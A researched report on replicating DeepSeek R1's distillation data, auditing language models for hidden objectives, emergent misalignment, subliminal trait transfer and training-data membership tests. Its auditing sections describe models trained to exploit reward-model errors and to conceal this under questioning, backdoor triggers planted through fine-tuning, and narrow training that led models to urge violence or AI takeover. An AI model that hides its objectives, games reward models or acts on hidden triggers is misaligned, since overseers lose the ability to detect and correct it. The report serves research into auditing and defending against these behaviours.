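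A second attempt in May was closer to the original. Hugging Face released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 checked traces from R1 in maths, code and science, and used it to train OpenR1-Distill-7B from the same base model as DeepSeek's. Both the base model and the dataset are named in the card, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*. The repository gives these scores:

| Benchmark | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
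|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Hugging Face's rebuilt model and DeepSeek's original are about level on three of the tests. On MATH-500, the rebuilt model is 4.5 points behind, or about 22 of the 500 problems, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. Hugging Face got this close with less than half as many examples as DeepSeek used, although it trained on them five times.

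The repository marks only this first stage of the plan as complete.

### A thousand experiments on the recipe

Other groups were building their own versions at the same time. One early dataset, Dolphin-R1, copied the size of DeepSeek's, with 800,000 examples from R1, Google's Gemini Flash and a collection of chats. The OpenThoughts project, led by researchers from several universities and companies, instead set out to find which choices made such a dataset effective.

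The project's first large dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, contained 114,000 questions with answers from R1, mostly in maths. Its second had about a million examples and drew heavily on Open-R1's maths data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on this second dataset was the first to match DeepSeek's model of that size using public reasoning data.

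For the third dataset, they ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In a typical experiment, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and compared the resulting model's average score on eight benchmarks. They kept the best option for that step and moved on to the next. They tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of maths questions and 14 of science questions, then ways to mix and filter the questions, the number of answers per question, ways to filter the answers, and the choice of teacher model.

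Some of the results were surprising:

- Questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen.
- Having the teacher answer the same question up to 16 times was a good way to get more data.
- QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks.
- None of the many methods for removing bad answers gave a significant improvement.
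- Choosing questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's response to them, worked better than filters commonly used for pretraining data.

The choice of questions made a big difference, even with the same teacher. The best source of maths questions produced a model that averaged 58.8 on maths benchmarks, compared with 38.6 for the lowest-scoring source shown beside it. DeepSeek's account gives the subjects of its questions and some idea of their origin, but an outsider following it could easily choose a much worse set.

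The result on answer filters is harder to interpret. DeepSeek and Hugging Face had both put effort into keeping only correct solutions. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* had also reported, from earlier work in the OpenThoughts project, that keeping traces that failed verification could harm a model. The later experiments by Guha and colleagues were more systematic, but they tested filters at one stage of one recipe. They also mostly tested the steps one at a time, although the best choice at one step may depend on choices made at others. Their results therefore don't show that DeepSeek's filtering was useless.

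### Scores beside DeepSeek's

The final dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 1.2 million examples with answers from QwQ-32B. Guha and colleagues used it to train OpenThinker3-7B, which they compared on twelve benchmarks with other models, including the model that Hugging Face had trained on 350,000 examples.

| Benchmark | OpenThinker3-7B | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
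| AIME 2024 | 69.0 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 39.7 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| Average of all twelve | 55.3 | 47.2 | 42.9 |

OpenThinker3-7B clearly does better overall than DeepSeek's model, but the GPQA comparison is suspect. Guha and colleagues report a 20.5-point improvement over DeepSeek's model, which scored 33.2 in their tests. DeepSeek reported 49.1 for the same model, and Hugging Face got 50.5 and 52.4 in separate tests. The two columns on the right also conflict with Hugging Face's results, in which the models in those columns scored almost the same on GPQA.

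Replacing 33.2 with DeepSeek's figure cuts the GPQA improvement to 4.6 points and the lead in the average from 12.4 points to 11.1, so the overall result still holds. The researchers also set aside four benchmarks until the experiments were over, and OpenThinker3-7B was well ahead on three of them, including AIME 2025. On the fourth, multiple-choice questions from a very hard general exam, it scored 10.2 against 12.4 for DeepSeek's model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training, scored 12.7, so that test probably isn't a useful measure of any of the three models.

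OpenThinker3-7B was trained from a different starting model than DeepSeek's, with a different teacher and about 50% more examples, so it was not a retraining of DeepSeek's model with only the missing part replaced. It is good evidence that public data can produce a better small reasoning model than DeepSeek's private data did, but only weak evidence about what the private data contained.

### Similar scores from different data

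Several different datasets led to similar scores, so a model's training data cannot be inferred from its score. Open-R1 came close to DeepSeek's results with 350,000 examples and no general conversations. Hugging Face's second update also describes two much smaller datasets that produced strong results in maths, s1K with 1,000 examples and LIMO with 817. "LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" suggests that a base model may already have learned most of what it needs in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If so, a rebuilt model could do well even if its fine-tuning data has little in common with the original.

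Even on a single test, models with equal scores can differ greatly in which problems they solve. Suppose two models each solve 15 of the 30 problems on AIME, for a score of 50%. They may have solved the same 15, or one may have solved exactly the problems that the other got wrong.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what DeepSeek trained its models to do. The original data included 177,812 general examples, and Mixture-of-Thoughts has no equivalent. A researcher who wants to know why DeepSeek's model writes fiction in a certain style, or what it learned to say about itself, would learn little from OpenR1-Distill-7B. The two models could behave quite differently in such conversations while getting nearly the same score in maths, and none of the comparisons above tested this.

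A rebuilt model also cannot show whether the original trained on test questions. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a benchmark, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may be affected. In one rebuilding project, Guha and colleagues removed examples that closely resembled their benchmark questions, and their model still scored higher than DeepSeek's. This suggests that a model of this size can reach such scores without much overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. Because their dataset is public, others can check how well the removal worked.

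Public datasets of this kind still depend on undisclosed data, because R1 and QwQ-32B generated the answers and the developers of those models have not released all their training data. People outside Alibaba can read all 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3, but they cannot trace why QwQ-32B answered as it did.

### Where these models stand now

In May 2025, DeepSeek updated R1 and released a new small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models and brings it up to date*. Researchers still use the small models DeepSeek released that January. For example, *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* tests one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Anyone who wanted to know whether that model had seen similar Bengali texts in fine-tuning would have to rely on DeepSeek's description,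 which says that the general examples were mostly in Chinese and English.

The substitute data has stayed in use longer than the models trained on it. In May 2026, the Hugging Face Hub showed about 15,100 downloads for the 220,000-problem *OpenR1-Math* dataset (2025) and 71 for the model Hugging Face trained on it. Newer base models make old fine-tuned models obsolete fairly quickly, but people can train the newer models on the same examples.

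## Auditing a model with and without its training data

The benchmarks in the last section measure how well a model solves problems. An alignment audit looks for goals or habits that developers or users would not want, such as flattering people, promoting a product or favouring one government's interests. The auditor usually doesn't know in advance which unwanted goals or habits a model has, if any.

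Most audits start with prompting the model and reading its replies, which can easily miss a trait that appears only under particular conditions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic would notice nothing odd. Trying more prompts may not help much. If a trait shows up in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who holds 1,000 conversations still has about a 90% chance of missing it. But the training data may contain hundreds of examples of the same trait, because whoever trained the model needed enough examples to instill it.

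### A model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret objective, then had four teams that didn't know the objective investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

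1. The model learned from synthetic documents about some fifty errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, they were said to prefer answers that recommend films, urge people to vote or add needless decimal places.
2. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these errors. The researchers held a few back, to see whether the model would exploit those too.
3. The researchers trained the model not to reveal any of this under questioning. This fitted the objective, because one of the supposed errors was giving very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

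The model did whatever it had learned reward models score highly, including things the second stage had never rewarded. A user would see only an occasional odd film recommendation.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Between them, the successful teams searched the data, tried unusual prompts and inspected the model's internal activity.

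This is weak evidence about training data specifically. Only four teams took part, they all audited the same model, and they differed in skill as well as access. Each team had either both the data and the weights or neither, so the result cannot show which mattered more.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings found it 42% of the time. The most important tools were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a tool that searched the training data by meaning. An agent that noticed a strange film recommendation could search for similar text and might find a document explaining it. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse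 on a model they were not tuned for.

### Concealment affects the model but not the data

The replication team used Llama 3.3 70B and released the weights and training data. They tried two methods that had worked on the original model. The first has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the second has it continue a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original study, the first revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who took 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing answer.

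On the replicated model, both tricks worked until the final stage of training and almost never after that. An automated questioner also failed, even when the researchers told it what the model was hiding. The training documents still described every error in plain language. Teaching a model to conceal a trait does not remove the evidence from its training files, so those files still give an auditor an advantage unless the developer withholds them.

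The replication did not include a new contest between teams. The researchers found one internal feature that was active both when the model exploited the errors and when it read the documents about them, but they could not tell whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used two methods to stop the model from admitting to it.

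An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
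| Many varied openings that the model's replies must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment method. For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

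The best tools seem to work partly by getting the model to produce text like its training data. Asking for passages to continue worked in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, whose training data consisted of such passages. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated them. (The next section covers other ways to recover training content from a model.)

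None of the tools gave the agent the training data, which would probably have made many of these audits much easier. For each model trained on conversations, half of the 6,000 conversations used to instil the behaviour demonstrated it. An auditor who read ten at random would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of seeing no demonstration, though they might not recognise a subtle one. Real datasets may be less revealing, because nobody writes examples to produce a trait they didn't plan.

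### Data access tested on its own

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing audits with and without training data. It studies the case where a company lets customers fine-tune its models and a customer may try to remove the safeguards. An AI agent rated the risk of 13 fine-tuned models, eight harmful and five harmless. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

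An auditor who rates everything as dangerous would catch every harmful model, so the researchers measured how many it caught while raising few false alarms:

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught, 1% false alarms | Harmful models caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
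| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The training data, questions and harmful requests adapted to fit the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the training data was far more useful than questioning the models, and even more useful when the auditor could design tests based on it. Several of the harmful models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain phrase or used a certain code, which the auditor could find in the data and then try on the model. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model whose training data is undisclosed can compare it with its base model, but would have to guess the phrase or code.

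The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, where a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. The auditor appeared to do slightly worse with both questions and data than with data alone, partly because questioning also turned up minor weaknesses in harmless models. The ranking of questions alone and data alone is much clearer, because the gap between them is large at both false-alarm rates.

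An auditor who has the dataset may also miss the harmful examples in it. In one of the harmful datasets, only 1% of examples were harmful, so someone who reads 20 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Egler and colleagues had other AI models summarise the whole dataset in pieces, and the auditor could then detect the problem.

### Flawed code and broader misbehaviour

An auditor may read and understand all the training data and still not foresee how it will affect a model. The standard example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming by recommending violence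 or stating that AI should take over from people.

A programmer who read the dataset could have spotted the flaws and predicted that the model would write insecure code. Predicting the wider misbehaviour would have been much harder, because nothing in the examples mentions harming people. Counting the flaws would not have been enough either. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter, and a reader could notice it but might not think it important.

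Models trained on secure code provided another control. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared them with models trained on insecure code, using GPT-4o and 12 open models. Each model completed sentences, including one about what it would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with ending the friendship after training on secure code, and with threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

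The effect replicated in GPT-4o but was less consistent in other models. Of the 12 open models, two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, and three showed it in only one. Schreiber and Goldstein also criticise the original measurements. The best-known results, with about 20% of answers misaligned, came from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

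The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps, but it became detectably more misaligned than the secure-code version only later. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment, with little loss on the coding task. To predict the outcome, an auditor would therefore need the base model and training settings as well as the dataset.

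Even a measured overall rate of bad behaviour doesn't show which kinds a model exhibits. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ considerably in what they did wrong. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models showed almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the misalignment, not the subject matter. The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, which leaves some doubt about individual results. They also cite cases in which others induced misalignment with individually harmless-looking examples, including statements of aesthetic preference.

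Early evidence suggests that people could predict the effect by studying the base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This approach requires the model's weights, and it does not show how to judge a dataset by reading it.

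### Why part of the data can mislead

The effect of training examples can also depend on what accompanies them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before.

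The researchers then mixed 20% cheating examples with 80% clean ones, which had an ordinary instruction. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 16% of the time when the prompt included the grading-script instruction. When the prompt had an ordinary instruction, the model gave misaligned answers no more often than before.

Their explanation is that the model needs contrasting examples to learn the trigger. When every example has the same instruction, training tends to associate the cheating with the programming task. When clean examples show the task without the cheating, training associates the cheating with the instruction instead, and the instruction becomes a trigger. An auditor who tested the cheating examples without the clean ones would have found them nearly harmless, and the clean examples are harmless by themselves.

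This makes incomplete disclosure riskier than it looks. A model page that lists only one of two training datasets could lead an auditor to test the wrong thing, even if both datasets are public and correctly named. So far, Clarke and colleagues have shown the effect in small models and with datasets built for the purpose, and it is unclear how often it happens by accident.

### A preference in a list of numbers

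In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can at least see that something is wrong with the data. Subliminal learning can occur with data that shows no visible sign of the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. A typical experiment has four steps, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. Researchers give a model an instruction such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." This model is the teacher.
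2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. For example, it might receive 378, 232, 489, 550 and add three more.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers take a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. They then ask for its favourite animal in many different ways.

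The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. In a later experiment in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Harmful traits can be passed on too. Of the harmful models that Egler and colleagues audited, the one their auditor detected least often had learned from number lists written by a misaligned teacher.

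Several controls help rule out simpler explanations. Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so researchers train a second student the same way on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses this control for preferences about animals, actors and politicians. Particular numbers might also be associated with the animal. When Cloud and colleagues tested this by shuffling the teacher's numbers among its replies, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order, the effect became much weaker. In their experiments, students made from a different base model than the teacher's generally did not pick up the trait.

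Cloud and colleagues explain the last result mathematically. The teacher is a slightly altered version of the base model. If the student starts from the same base, a small training step that makes its outputs more like the teacher's tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also makes its responses about cats a little more like the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a model with different starting weights may connect the same number patterns with something else.

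### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. Most of these experiments train only an adapter, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak when the adapter was very small or very large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Whether a student model showed its teacher's trait also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. A Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher was trained with Qwen's default system prompt. At one adapter size, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without one. The original model's rate was 8.9%. This is reassuring for users whose prompts differ from the training prompt, but an auditor who tests the model with the wrong prompt could conclude that the trait is absent.

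Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute part of this. They got the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They also found that teacher and student do not strictly need the same base model. Their study covers many combinations of Pythia and OLMo models and compares each student with controls trained on numbers from an ordinary model:

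| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| A Pythia and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

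The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. In Pythia, transfer is much larger when the models share a base model, although some occurs without one. The gap was smaller in OLMo, where the median increase was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and pretraining data.

The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student got worse at ordinary language, which a developer would probably notice. Tang and colleagues also tested distillation in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, and found that a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. That method needs direct access to the teacher, so it matters less for people who download a finished dataset from the Hub. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in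 which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text filtered to remove mentions of the preference.

The amount of data may also matter. According to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), some traits become more visible in students as the teacher generates more examples. Many public fine-tuning datasets are far larger than the 10,000 lists in a typical experiment.

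### The case for recording the teacher model

Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B to steer customers towards its own products, then uses that model to write 100,000 solutions to maths problems. It removes every solution that mentions a product and publishes the rest. A student fine-tunes a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 8B on them and fills in the model card correctly:

```
base_model: meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B
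datasets:
- example-company/maths-solutions
```

An auditor could read all 100,000 solutions and find only maths. The experiments suggest that the student's model might still have picked up some of the sales habit, though none of them tested this case. If the dataset's page named the teacher, the auditor could see that the teacher and the student's model shared a base model. The auditor could also test the teacher, where the habit should be much stronger and easier to find, then look for it in the student's model.

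The dataset's page would have to name the exact version of the teacher model. "Llama 3.1 8B" would be misleading here, because the company had fine-tuned that model first. The main teacher for the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models was an intermediate version of R1 that outsiders cannot download, so they could not test it even if they knew its exact name. The page should also include any system prompt, since in most of these experiments an instruction was the only difference between the teacher and its base model.

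An auditor who knew the teacher and its prompt still could not predict exactly what the student learned. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers, so they had apparently learned the topic but not the attitude. In contrast, students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when their teachers loved it and 3% when their teachers hated it.

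The teacher's own training data can also affect how much of a preference it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that expressed the preference in different ways. Teachers whose documents stated it at the start instead of the end had about the same preference but passed on much less of it. An auditor who measured only the teachers' preference for bears would have missed that difference.

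Researchers have recovered some of these traits by analysing the number lists or the student's weights, so an audit may still succeed when the teacher is undisclosed. However, it requires more specialised work to find information that the dataset's creator could have disclosed in one line.

A teacher model may not be necessary to change a model's preferences. In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's stated favourite animal using lists of truly random numbers. They calculated which numbers would push the model towards or away from naming a certain animal, and had the training program ignore some of them when it adjusted the weights. Two developers could therefore use the same base model and the same public file of random numbers, with no teacher to declare, and get models with different preferences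 because their training code ignored different numbers.

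## Testing what a model was trained on

When a model's page does not list its training data, outsiders can look for evidence in the model itself. If they suspect a particular dataset, they can test for signs that the model was trained on it. Otherwise, they can compare the model's internal activity with that of its base model and try to infer what the fine-tuning was about. Developers can also keep a record of the training run that others can check later. The makers of Reflection 70B had no such record, so releasing their data a month late could not settle the argument about the model.

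### Why training text has a lower loss

A language model processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that do come next in the training data, so a model trained on a text usually gives that text's tokens higher probabilities than a model that wasn't. Membership inference uses this to estimate whether a given text was in the training data.

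The standard measure is the loss. For a text x with n tokens, it is:

```
loss(x) = −(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)]
```

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token, given the tokens before it. The simplest test treats a text as training data if its loss is low enough. This can wrongly flag text that is easy to predict. A stock phrase such as "consult your doctor if symptoms persist" has a low loss in almost any model, even if the model wasn't trained on that text.

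*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a common correction, which compares the model's loss with that of a smaller reference model that has memorised little. For a fine-tuned model there is a better reference, namely its own base model, which had the same pretraining and differs only in what came afterwards:

```
score(x) = loss of base model on x − loss of fine-tuned model on x
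```

Suppose a medical answer has four tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The average losses are 1.38 and 0.70, so the score is 0.68. Suppose the stock phrase has losses of 0.60 and 0.50, for a score of 0.10. Going by the fine-tuned model's loss alone, the stock phrase looks more like training data. Comparing with the base model reverses the order, because the base model already predicted the stock phrase well.

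This works best when the base model is public, as it usually is for models on the Hub. Someone testing a base model's pretraining data has no earlier version of the model for comparison.

However, a positive score does not prove that a model was trained on the tested text. A model fine-tuned on medical answers gets better at predicting medical answers in general, including ones it never trained on. The tester needs to know what scores to expect from similar texts that were not in the training data. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard had no such comparison. They had a fixed cut-off of 0.85, and the result could change with the choice of reference model.

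### Tests that detected dates instead of training data

For a while, membership inference seemed to work well on large language models. Researchers usually took a model that was already public and collected texts from before its training cut-off, such as old Wikipedia articles, as likely training data. They used newer texts from the same source as the comparison. Some reported an AUC of up to 0.8. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text, so guessing gets 0.5.)

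But old and new articles differ in other ways, such as the events and people they mention. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such differences with a classifier that only counts the words in a text. They applied it to six collections that more than ten papers had used to evaluate membership tests, and it often did better than the published tests. The classifier could not have detected training data because it didn't use the language model, so at least part of the tests' apparent success may have come from recognising the period or style of a text.

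*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. It replaced the supposed training texts with Wikipedia articles from a validation set, which developers keep out of training, and compared these with articles written after 2023. The tests still distinguished the two groups.

Matching the dates may not solve the problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that slight differences in how people collect two sets of texts can be enough to tell the sets apart. Two sets may also be similar on average but differ in their most unusual texts, and a test that flags only the highest scores depends on those texts.

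This objection undermines the evidence for many tests, but it does not show that membership inference is impossible. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that pretraining data is hard to detect because the datasets are huge, developers often train on each text only once, and the training texts share many phrases with texts outside the dataset. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and developers often train on them several times. Fine-tuning also makes a fair experiment practical. Meeus and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on a random part of a small dataset and using the rest for comparison, so that the two groups differ only in whether the model trained on them.

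### A test with a limit on false alarms

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) does something close to this in two fine-tuning cases. It also offers tests for whether a model was trained on a particular document, whether it was trained on any document in a collection, and which documents in the collection it was trained on.

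All three tests start by scoring documents:

1. The auditor calculates several measures for each document, such as its loss and how that compares with the base model's.
2. A logistic regression, fitted to a small set of documents whose status the auditor already knows, combines the measures into one score.
3. The auditor scores a separate calibration set of similar documents that the model did not train on.
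4. The rank of a document's score among the calibration scores gives a p-value:

```
p = (1 + calibration documents scoring at least as high) / (calibration documents + 1)
```

If two of 99 calibration documents score at least as high as the suspect document, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. An auditor who flags only documents with a p-value of 0.05 or less should wrongly flag at most 5% of documents that were not in the training data.

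Long documents need an extra step because the evidence may lie in a single passage. Niu and colleagues split them into chunks, calculate a p-value for each, and average the values of cot(πp). This function is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 318 when p is 0.001. If one chunk in eight has a p-value of 0.001 and the others are near 0.5, the result is about 40, whereas an average of the plain p-values would barely change. The auditor then ranks the combined score against the calibration documents as before.

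For a whole collection, the auditor compares all its scores with all the calibration scores. The test statistic is the energy distance:

```
2 × E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|
```

U and U′ are scores drawn at random from the suspect collection, V and V′ are scores from the calibration set, and E means the average. The result is zero if both groups' scores have the same distribution, and grows as the distributions diverge. A program checks whether a value could be due to chance by shuffling the documents between the groups many times and recalculating the result each time. The test can reveal a pattern across a hundred documents even if none of them is convincing on its own.

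To identify individual documents, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. If there are 100 documents and the auditor accepts that, on average, up to 10% of those flagged will be wrong, the limit is 0.001 for the smallest p-value, 0.002 for the next, and so on. If the twentieth p-value is 0.018, which is within its limit of 0.020, and no later p-value is within its own limit, the auditor flags the first twenty documents. The size of the calibration set determines the smallest possible p-value. With 99 calibration documents, it is 0.01, which is the limit for the tenth document, so the procedure flags either at least ten documents or none.

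These guarantees depend on the calibration documents being interchangeable with the suspect documents that were not in the training data. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure from this, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the error limits by no more than its own size. A departure of 0.05 would raise a 10% limit to at most 15%. But an auditor of a real model usually can't measure the departure, so they can't use the theorem to judge how far to trust a particular result.

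### Results on fine-tuned models

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned two models themselves, so they knew which documents each was trained on. They trained one on Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic educational texts, and the other on HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with answers.

| | Cosmopedia | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-2.8B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
| Training | 10,000 texts, ten passes | 89,732 records, two passes |
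| AUC for single documents | 0.848 | 0.970 |
| Training documents caught, 1% false alarms | 15.2% | 53.5% |
| Training documents caught, 5% false alarms | 39.0% | 82.1% |
| Collections detected when half the documents were training data | 96.7% to 100% | 100% |
| Training documents listed in those collections | Less than a third | About 75% |

The collections had 30, 50 or 100 documents. On average, fewer than 10% of the documents the test listed as training data were listed wrongly, as intended. Detecting that a collection contained training data was much easier than identifying which documents had been used, but it became harder when only a small share of the collection had been used. When that share was 10% of a Cosmopedia collection, the test detected it between 9% and 26% of the time.

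Pretraining data was harder to identify. In a test on scientific papers, the procedure identified only 11% to 13% of the training documents, even when the model had been trained on every paper in the collection. Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data is easier to detect because the model makes repeated passes over it. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not explain why, of the two fine-tuned models, the one trained with fewer passes gave much better results.

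The simple score described earlier, base loss minus fine-tuned loss, did worse than the combined score in both cases. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 9.9% of the training documents in Cosmopedia and 1.5% in HealthCareMagic, hardly better than guessing. Its AUC for HealthCareMagic was 0.76, so it ranked documents reasonably well overall, but its highest scores were too unreliable to support an accusation. Another single measure, the change in an answer's probability when the model is also given partly masked versions of the record, caught 29.3%.

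### How well this answers the objection

In both fine-tuning cases, the comparison texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, which removes most of the concern about dates and sources. Even so, when Niu and colleagues used a calibration set with too many long answers from HealthCareMagic, the share of wrong entries rose above 10% in collections with few training records. An auditor who gathers comparison texts from a different website could easily introduce a larger mismatch.

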